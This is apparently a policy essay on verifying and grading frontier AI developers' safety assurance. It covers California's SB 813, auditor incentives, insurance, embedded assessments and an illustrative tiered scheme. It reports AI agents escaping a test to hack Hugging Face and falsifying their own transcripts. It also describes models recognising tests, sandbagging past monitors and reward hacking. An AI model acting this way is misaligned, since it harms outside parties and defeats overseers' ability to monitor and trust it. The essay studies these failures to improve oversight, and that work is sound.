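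Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of losing a lawsuit and paying $1 billion, an expected cost of $10 million a year. A good audit report that cut that chance by a tenth would save the developer an expected $1 million a year, and a bad one that raised it by a tenth would cost the same amount. Developers that expect good reports have the most reason to volunteer, so early audits could be weak evidence about the rest of the industry. The FDA had the same problem when it piloted precertification with companies it had reason to think were good.

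Earlier versions of SB 813 offered developers much more. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed a version under which a private body could certify a developer. Courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

A 2026 draft of SB 813, described in a California Assembly analysis, included an "advanced safety standard". According to BSA, a trade group for software companies, amendments on 24 August removed that standard, the accompanying minimum standards and the state commission the bill would have created. BSA welcomed the changes but still thought it premature for one state to set up its own framework for IVOs. Having two levels of standard might have brought the state closer to giving a grade. As enacted, the bill gives developers less reason to have an audit or to game one.

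### The November recommendations

Days after Newsom signed the laws, his *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) moved up the agency's deadlines. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, instead of 1 January 2028, and open the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, instead of 1 January 2029. (Mondaq's summary applies both 2027 dates to the registry, but the order's May date applies only to IVOs.) The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

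The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether to make independent verification compulsory. These came in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates the report to 16 November, and Newsom presented it in Washington two days later.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards. Independent assessors would test and verify compliance while a developer trains, develops and deploys its models. UA.News reports that licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. SB 813 doesn't require anyone to send regulators this evidence.

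According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or lacked expertise. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, so an assessor's earlier judgement could be compared with those incidents sooner. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) says the 85-page report deals with keeping audits accurate so they don't become "regulatory theater".

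The report's recommendations bind nobody unless the Legislature acts. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models. Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation. If lawmakers adopted every recommendation, developers would face mandatory standards and inspections, but not necessarily a grade that gives better companies more freedom.

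### Other governments

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's current law by requiring annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. Developers there won't be able to avoid a bad report by declining an audit. But a developer can comply with the rules without having good assurance, so one that barely complies may look much like one whose checks are excellent.

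In Connecticut, private bodies would judge AI developers, and their certification would be closer to a pass than to a graded rating. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five of these independent verification organizations (IVOs) in a pilot lasting several years. Certification would help a company in court but wouldn't fully protect it from liability.

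The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. It had not become law by late November. The administration has relied on voluntary measures, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September and which the government can't enforce in court. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

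The European Commission published its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is legally binding. Those with the most advanced models agree to write a safety framework, report to the Commission's AI Office on each model's risks and, with some exceptions, bring in outside evaluators. Officials may find a developer's work inadequate, but the code has no scale for ranking developers.

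| Arrangement | Status in late November 2026 | Result for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits' ratings | Published without legal force | Grade or percentage |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, but audits are voluntary | Report, with some weight in court |
| California's recommendations | Need legislation | Findings for regulators on whether it meets state standards |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Yearly compliance report |
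| Connecticut pilot | Law, with up to five IVOs | Pass, with some weight in court |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Report to federal overseers |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to complying with a binding law | Developer's own reports, open to official challenge |
| White House accord | Voluntary | External auditor's work, with no public grade |

No regulator in this table grades a developer's assurance. Only the nonprofits give grades, and they can't compel evidence. Governments are gaining that power, but they use it to check compliance. Connecticut will have something like conditional certification if it lets IVOs withdraw a certificate from a developer whose checks deteriorate. The only reward for being certified is some help if the developer is sued.

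### Who chooses and pays the verifier?

The idea of licensed private verifiers owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who also advised on California's November report. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed *regulatory markets*, in which a government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. The government would supervise these regulators and could revoke their licences.

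AI Frontiers summarises the case for private verifiers before criticising it. The argument is that officials understand frontier models less well than the companies building them, and that rules legislators fix in advance soon go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve their methods. Dean Ball, who supports a version of the idea, compares it to bank supervision. But American bank examiners are public employees, and banks don't negotiate fees with them.

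The essay objects that developers would usually select and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier could then win business by being cheap, quick and agreeable. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported far more honestly when the companies they audited no longer chose or paid them. Conflicts of interest can also affect the people designing a scheme. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, according to a 2025 California Senate analysis.

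There is already some evidence of this dependence in AI. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that developers keep working with them. METR investigated after AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used $400,000 worth of *tokens*, the units in which developers charge for their models, and that OpenAI paid for them.

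A developer can therefore influence an inquiry without paying a fee, by deciding how much access to provide and for how long. A central fund for auditors' fees would not remove this dependence unless the law also gave auditors a right to use the models. This doesn't mean METR was lenient with OpenAI, and an investigator that had to pay $400,000 for the model's services might have done a much smaller investigation.

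SB 813 lets a developer pay an IVO at reasonable market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but a verifier can still hope that the developer will hire it again. Suppose a verifier makes $1 million a year from each of five developers and expects to keep each one for five more years. If a harsh report creates a 30% chance that the developer leaves, it costs the verifier $1.5 million on average. If California discovers that a lenient report was misleading and removes the verifier, the verifier loses all five clients, worth $25 million. The verifier therefore expects to make more money by being lenient if the chance of being caught and removed is below 6%.

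A verifier with 50 such clients would have $250 million at stake, and a 0.6% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it. This suggests that the problem is worse in frontier AI than in trades with many customers, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. A verifier that offends one of them may lose a large share of its income. Independence rules can limit this pressure, but they don't increase the number of potential clients.

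The November report recommends that California consider having officials assign verifiers to developers, which would give verifiers less to gain by pleasing the companies they examine. Assignments would probably have to be long because frontier models are hard to evaluate. Over several years, though, a team might become friendlier with the company's staff. Officials would also need a way to detect bad work, since a verifier with guaranteed business and no oversight has little reason to be thorough.

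### Paying verifiers for what they catch

Paying verifiers a reward for each violation they find may not solve this. In the game-theory model of regulatory markets in *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), developers learn which private regulators are thorough and behave safely when they face one. The thorough regulators then find no violations and earn no reward.

A verifier might have to choose between a cursory audit that catches no unsafe practices and a thorough one that catches them all but costs $20,000 more. Developers know which audit they will get and take risks only if it will be cursory. If the government pays the verifier $100,000 for each unsafe practice it catches, neither audit earns anything, because the cursory one misses the unsafe practices and developers facing the thorough one have none to catch. Verifiers will therefore stop doing thorough audits to save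 the $20,000.

Bova and colleagues recommend *vigilant incentives* instead. The government pays every verifier except those found to have missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. If the payment is $100,000, the thorough verifier now keeps $80,000. The cursory one keeps the full amount only if nobody discovers what it missed, so it earns less on average than the thorough one once the chance of discovery exceeds 20%. Unlike a bounty, this scheme can pay good verifiers for preventing violations.

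The government still has to catch at least one in five of the failures itself. It could repeat a random sample of audits or compare old reports with later incidents. But the reason for hiring private verifiers was that officials can't judge a frontier model well enough. If that also prevents them from doing these checks, a careless verifier will keep its payment almost every time. The incentive is also weaker for dangers that may take years to appear, because the verifier will have spent the money long before anyone knows whether its work deserved payment.

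### Would insurers judge developers better?

As an alternative, AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance for harm their models might cause. The insurer would assess the risk before setting a price. An insurer that was too lenient would lose money when claims came in. A verifier that makes the same mistake may lose a client or a licence, but it doesn't normally pay for the damage.

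The essay describes SB 813 as having failed, but a revised version later passed, on 30 August. The version the essay criticises would have protected developers from liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state. The enacted law omits that protection, which weakens one objection to SB 813 because a lenient verifier now has less to offer developers. The concern about who hires the verifier still applies, and it applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to hire one.

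Insurance seems best suited to harms frequent enough to price and small enough for an insurer to pay for. AI agents breaking into other companies' systems may become one such harm. After a few years of claims, an insurer could compare developers' records, charge careless developers more and refuse to cover the worst. Its premiums would work like grades, with the advantage that the insurer would lose money if they were wrong.

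Insurers have much less reason to demand precautions against the largest disasters, because a policy limits how much they pay. Alaga and colleagues count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 10,000 people or costs society at least $100 billion. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and its policy pays out at most $1 billion. The expected harm to society is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. A precaution that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would cut the expected harm to society by $50 million a year. It would cut the insurer's expected payout by only $500,000, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

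Lawmakers could require more cover, but there may be no insurer with enough capital to pay the claims. Insurers would also have few past disasters to base prices on, and one that charged too little might collect premiums for decades before finding out. Competition could make underpricing worse, because developers would choose their insurer, much as they choose a verifier, and the insurer that most underestimated the risk could offer the lowest price.

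Insurers could still improve the market for verification by hiring the verifiers themselves. A verifier's client would then lose money if the verifier missed a problem, up to the limit of the policy. For harm beyond that limit, a government would have to set the precautions and either check them itself or pay someone other than the developer or its insurer to check them.

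## Could a regulator certify AI developers' assurance conditionally?

No government yet gives an AI developer more freedom for checking itself well. If one did, a developer with a good grade might release minor updates without waiting for approval.

The grade would have to cover more than tests of the models. The table divides a developer's assurance into six parts.

| Part of the assurance | What an assessor could check |
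|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions about how a model could cause serious harm |
| Model testing | Whether the tests would reveal a dangerous ability, and whether a second team gets the same results |
| Monitoring of internal AI use | How much activity the monitors cover, how much misbehaviour they catch and how soon a person reviews it |
| Security | Whether AI agents can reach systems they shouldn't, and whether outsiders could steal a model |
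| Incident reporting | Whether reports match the internal logs, and how quickly they arrive |
| Power of safety staff | Whether safety staff have ever delayed a release, and what happened when managers disagreed |

Internal use belongs on the list because developers now rely on *agents*, AI models that carry out long tasks such as writing and running code, to help build their next models. These agents can do harm before the developer has a new product to sell.

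### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models before release, through an external connection. They could question a model but not see what the developer's own agents were allowed to do or whether anyone read the monitors' warnings. An *embedded assessment* gives outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments.

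In March 2026 one employee of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, both in what the monitors covered and in how reliably they recognised misbehaviour. Anthropic fixed one within 24 hours. Some would have been very hard to find without knowing the company's infrastructure, so a review of documents would probably have missed them. But METR's account does not mention testing whether warnings reached somebody who acted on them, or describe a formal procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix a flaw.

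The second assessment was the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They couldn't query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and agents had falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. OpenAI also had the right to remove almost any nonpublic information from the published report.

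METR lists a third exercise, published on 22 October, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. They also found new vulnerabilities. At each company, one or two people found flaws within three weeks, which suggests that such flaws were not rare. The exercises don't show which company has better monitoring, because the teams examined different systems and a skilled attacker may find more flaws in a good system than a less skilled one finds in a bad system.

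Charnock and colleagues want to make such assessments continuous. Evaluators would have the same access as the developer's risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as intended. They would examine how the developer monitors its internal agents, how it limits what those agents can reach, and how aligned its models are during training and use. They would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would say whether any cuts affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators.

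This proposal is not certification, because a developer gains no extra freedom from a good report. The paper suggests that a standard rating could help readers compare developers if the assessments had similar scope and methods. A regulator could use embedded evaluators as its assessors, but it couldn't let developers withdraw before publication, an option the paper discusses, because they would tend to publish only their good grades.

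### Claims that somebody can check later

A grade based on such evidence would have to meet five conditions. Someone must be able to check the developer's claims later. Assessors must observe the developer repeatedly and understand its work. The developer's processes must stay stable enough for the grade to remain accurate, and a downgrade must take effect before serious harm occurs.

Some claims can be checked against later events. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. The Hugging Face attack then went undetected because one kind of monitor did not run on the tests involved. The percentage may have been accurate for the activity it described, but it was a poor guide to the rest. A regulator could record such claims in advance, specify exactly what they cover, and lower the developer's rating when an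 incident contradicts them.

Catastrophes are too rare for this kind of back-testing. If one developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and another has a 0.1% chance, the first has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one and the second has a 99% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help a regulator tell them apart.

An assessor can instead plant staged misbehaviour in the activity that a monitor reviews. If the monitor catches all 300 planted cases, the assessor can rule out only miss rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, because a monitor that misses 1% of such cases would still have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching them all. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a miss. Even a 1% miss rate may be too high. If agents made 200 serious attempts to cause harm in a year, a monitor with that rate would have an 87%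 chance of missing at least one.

This calculation treats the 300 cases as independent. If they are variations on ten ideas, and the monitor either catches or misses every variation on an idea, the assessor effectively has only ten cases. The miss rate could then be as high as 26%.

The result also applies only to the kind of case the assessor planted. Anthropic tested a monitor on known examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit for a task without properly doing it. The monitor reliably detected about 90% of them. In a much harder version of the test, about 40% of cases fell below the severity threshold, although Anthropic considers those conditions unrealistically adversarial. A regulator could certify a claim about a defined set of cases, but not about whatever a future model might do.

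### When a model recognises a test

Staff may behave better while inspectors are watching. An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, even if nobody at the company intends it to. An honest developer can then report its test results accurately and still mislead its regulator.

Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 model in which the rate at which its written reasoning showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of training. The true rate of awareness may be higher, since a model could recognise a test without writing about it. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra, when prompted to, could deliberately underperform in ways that escaped monitors designed to catch this. This doesn't establish that the model underperforms deliberately without being prompted.

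Anthropic has more direct evidence of the risk in relying on tests. Its automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment in one version of a model that it had trained to seek rewards, yet that version was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated Hugging Face attack.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests and misbehaves in 0.5% of those, but misbehaves in 5% of all other tasks. The developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1.4% (0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5%), when the true rate in ordinary tasks is 5%. Running more of the same tests would only make the 1.4% estimate more precise.

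Assessors can try to get around this by sampling the model's real work or making planted cases harder to distinguish from it. They can also examine versions saved during training, because Charnock and colleagues report that signs of scheming may appear partway through and be invisible in the finished model. None of these methods is certain to work, so a regulator should give a passed test less weight than a failed one.

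### Repeated observation by people who understand the work

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Two of them covered the risks of automating AI research, in the February and August 2026 reports. That is closer to repeated observation than anything a regulator has done, but each review assessed a document that Anthropic had written. As of early November, METR's list does not include a repeat of either three-week monitoring exercise at the same company.

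METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a broader exercise that compared four companies over the same month. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and answered a questionnaire about internal AI use. METR stated that no company had removed information important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A regulator could repeat this exercise every few months to see which companies were improving, but developers currently choose whether to take part.

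The same exercises show that outsiders can understand the work, but very few of them are available. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so the shortage seems to be of people more than money. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets also becomes a target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key for publicly available models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

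Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments know little about how AI models are built and behave beyond what companies choose to disclose. The people who know more are bound to secrecy. A regulator could hire some of them, but would have to deal with their loyalties to former employers.

Some public examiners are starting to get practice in judging AI assurance at banks. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gave its bank examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI. One of its six headings is assurance, which means showing through testing, documentation, independent review and oversight of suppliers that controls still work. The framework imposes no new requirements on banks, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Because it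 covers companies that use AI, examiners won't learn from it how to judge the training of a frontier model.

### Processes and standards that change

Bank examiners could once study a loan scorecard and expect it to stay the same for some time. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, contrast this with AI models, which change continuously and behave probabilistically. A developer's checks also change quickly. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that it occasionally updates its monitoring filters without evaluating the effect on how much they catch.

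Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that a developer changes something important enough to make its grade wrong. After three months the grade has a 73% chance of still being right, and after a year only 28%. An annual certificate would be out of date for much of its term. A quarterly one would be more reliable, particularly if major changes suspended it automatically.

The developer can also change the standard. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The case for this exception has some force, since one company's pause might only let a less careful rival get ahead. But an assessor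 checking compliance with the company's own policy would have had to fail it for continuing without adequate safeguards before the rewrite, and could not do so afterwards if the company lacked such a lead.

The revision loosened some commitments, but it also built the policy around regular risk reports, which gave METR more to review. A regulator could allow changes like that at any time but treat a weaker commitment as a reason to reassess the developer. The regulator would also need its own baseline requirements, because grading developers only on whether they keep their promises rewards those that promise little.

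### Downgrades that come too late

The Hugging Face attack took place on 11–13 July 2026. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic also failed at first to detect incidents in which models under test got into the systems of three organisations. Both companies noticed only after the harm had happened, and a regulator can't downgrade a developer for something the developer hasn't noticed.

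Faster reporting would still help prevent a second incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about the attack. It contrasts this with assessments suggesting that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

A downgrade could come before serious harm only if the regulator acted on smaller warnings, such as a monitor that stopped running or an agent that got access it didn't need. The regulator would also have to restrict what the developer does internally, because stopping sales would leave the agents inside the company running. Such restrictions are expensive, and OpenAI described the cost and delay to its research after the attack as "great". A regulator that decided on them case by case would be under pressure to wait for better evidence, so it should decide beforehand what will trigger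 them.

On the evidence from 2025 and 2026, embedded assessors come closest to meeting the condition that assessors understand the work. A few claims can be checked, and repeated observation has begun, though only at companies that volunteer. Developers' processes change too much for a grade to stay valid for long, and no procedure exists for downgrading a developer. A regulator could reasonably use a grade to decide where to look first, but would find it much harder to justify skipping a test of a dangerous new model because its developer had a good grade.

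### An illustrative scheme

The following scheme is an illustration, and no government has proposed it in this form. It would give developers some freedom, but the grade would not replace tests of dangerous abilities.

As a baseline, every developer would have to keep complete logs of its internal agents' activity, report serious incidents within 48 hours and give continuous access to assessors whom the regulator assigns and pays. An outside team would test every substantially more capable model before the developer released it or used it widely inside the company. A named safety officer could stop a release, and if the board overruled the officer, it would have to explain why to the regulator.

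| Level | Evidence needed | Freedom earned | Trigger for moving down a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close oversight | None; new developers start here | None: the regulator approves every release and every major increase in internal agents' permissions | Already the lowest level |
| Notice | Main claims hold up for two quarters | May release minor updates after 14 days' notice unless the regulator objects | Monitors fail two sets of planted cases, or the developer misses a deadline for fixing a serious flaw |
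| Discretion | Main claims hold up for four quarters, and safety staff can show that managers act on their objections | May release minor updates at once and report them afterwards | Either of the triggers above, a main claim that proves wrong, or a weaker safety framework |

Any developer that failed to report a serious incident or refused to give access would move straight to close oversight. Every grade would expire after three months unless the assessors renewed it. A major change to the monitors would suspend the freedoms until somebody had tested the new version, but would not count against the developer.

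Suppose a developer at the notice level claims that its monitors catch at least 95% of a defined kind of misbehaviour. Each quarter the assessors plant 200 cases of that kind. If the monitors catch exactly 95%, they will miss ten on average. The regulator counts 16 or more misses as a failure. A developer with a 95% catch rate would fail in about 4.4% of quarters, while one with a 90% catch rate would fail in about 86%.

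An honest developer with a 4.4% chance of failing each quarter has a 17% chance of failing at least once in four quarters. The regulator therefore plants a second set of 200 before changing a developer's level, and watches the developer more closely in the meantime. If the two sets are independent, the chance of wrongly downgrading an honest developer falls to about 0.2% a quarter, but the chance of downgrading the weaker one also falls, from 86% to about 73%. If the weaker developer escapes a downgrade, it would probably fail again within a quarter or two. That delay is tolerable only because the baseline tests continue throughout.

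### How a developer might game it

The simplest way to game the scheme would be to define the claim narrowly. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a quarter, and the developer classes 50,000 of them as experiments outside its coverage claim. If the monitors cover 99.9% of the rest, the developer can truthfully report 99.9% coverage, although the monitors cover only 94.9% of all tasks. The excluded tasks might well be the riskiest. Assessors would need to see the total number of tasks and choose for themselves which ones to sample.

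A developer could also split a large upgrade into small ones. If the scheme required outside testing whenever a capability score rose by more than 5%, three updates of 4% each would raise the score by 12.5% without a test. The regulator can prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that an outside team tested.

A developer could also tune its monitors to catch only the planted cases, so assessors would have to write new cases regularly and base some of them on incidents at other companies.

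Juneja and Sane argue that heavier documentation requirements lead banks to choose AI models that are easy to document. An AI developer might similarly keep a simple, well-documented monitor instead of a better one that is hard to explain. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators can't see. A safety officer's power to stop a release could also be merely formal if everybody knows that using it would end the officer's career. Assessors could look for past objections and check what happened to them, but a lack of recorded objections might only mean that there was no cause for any.

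The top level needs particular attention because, as Harrington's model showed, a good grade can leave a company free to cheat if inspections decline. The assessors in this scheme would so stay at every company, whatever its level. That makes certification more expensive for the regulator, which would save time on approvals but hardly any on inspection.

### The case for supervising developers like banks

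Kevin Werbach and Peter Conti-Brown of the Wharton School have looked to bank supervision as a model for AI. Charnock and colleagues list their paper, *Supervising Risk: A New Deal for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), among those arguing that AI could borrow from industries with on-site reviews. In an earlier series in the newsletter The Road to Accountable AI, Werbach and Conti-Brown promised "lessons (and anti-lessons)" from banking.

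Conti-Brown explains the reasoning most clearly, in a law review article on banks. Banks manage their own risks from day to day, but the government must keep control of the risk that remains because it has in effect guaranteed the financial system, so the two share the work unequally. No government has guaranteed AI developers, but the public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, so the argument still applies reasonably well. It supports letting developers run their own checks under a supervisor who can overrule them.

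Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues for giving supervisors discretion. Supervisors gather information and decide how to act on it, sometimes with little accountability, but he thinks they often do this effectively. A fixed rule about monitoring could be obsolete within months, while a supervisor could change its request the next week. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* considers the objections that supervision could become burdensome and lose focus on the gravest risks, that shared information could leak, and that officials could use their discretion arbitrarily. It concludes that none of these is strong enough to rule out supervision.

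The record of bank examiners gives more reason for doubt. At Silicon Valley Bank, they saw the weak controls and did too little about them. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook who supports bank-style supervision of AI, admits that supervisors have sometimes identified risks without acting and have come under pressure from the firms they oversee. In *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* ("AI companies need close supervision"), Hughes suggests moving lead examiners to a different company every three years. He would also test whether staff can override or shut down an AI system in emergencies the company has not seen in advance. This test would be a good addition to a rating because, unlike a policy document, it shows what people do when something goes wrong.

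Others disagree about who should supervise. Thomas (2026) proposes a self-regulatory body under federal supervision, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Google has published its own version of this proposal, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants the industry to fund such a body. Such a body could probably hire experts faster than a government agency, but it would have to show that the companies paying for it had no say over their own grades. A hostile blog post, *Experts Everywhere* (2026), questions the need for another body of experts.

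### The case for direct testing or licensing

A regulator that tests a model directly doesn't have to infer its safety from the developer's habits. A careful AI developer could still build a dangerous model, just as a careful software maker could sell a bad medical app. Hadfield compares AI to electricity, which governments regulate directly, along with the products that run on it. Direct testing is also fairer to a new company, which has no record and would otherwise have to wait for a good grade.

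The regulator's direct tests could also give misleading results if the model recognises them, just as the developer's tests can. And they reveal little about whether a company's monitors are running or whether its staff can report a problem. Embedded assessors can examine both, so testing and grading would partly make up for each other's gaps.

Licensing would give the regulator a way to stop a model. Hadfield's version starts with registration. Developers would confidentially tell the government how large their most advanced models are, what data they used, which tests they ran and what they know about the risks. They would not have to pass anything at first. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they didn't check that a model was registered. The government could then halt a model's deployment quickly by suspending its registration, even if the developer was abroad.

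This is simpler than a three-level grade and leaves less to game, since a developer gains nothing by looking better than it needs to. A developer may still hide what it knows, which is why Hadfield wants penalties for fraudulent or incomplete disclosure. The suspension power would also make a rating more useful, because a downgrade would immediately affect sales. But buyers' checks don't cover a model that its developer is still testing, and the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own tests. To cover that case, the licence would have to apply to internal use, and the regulator would again need somebody inside the company to see whether the developer was complying.
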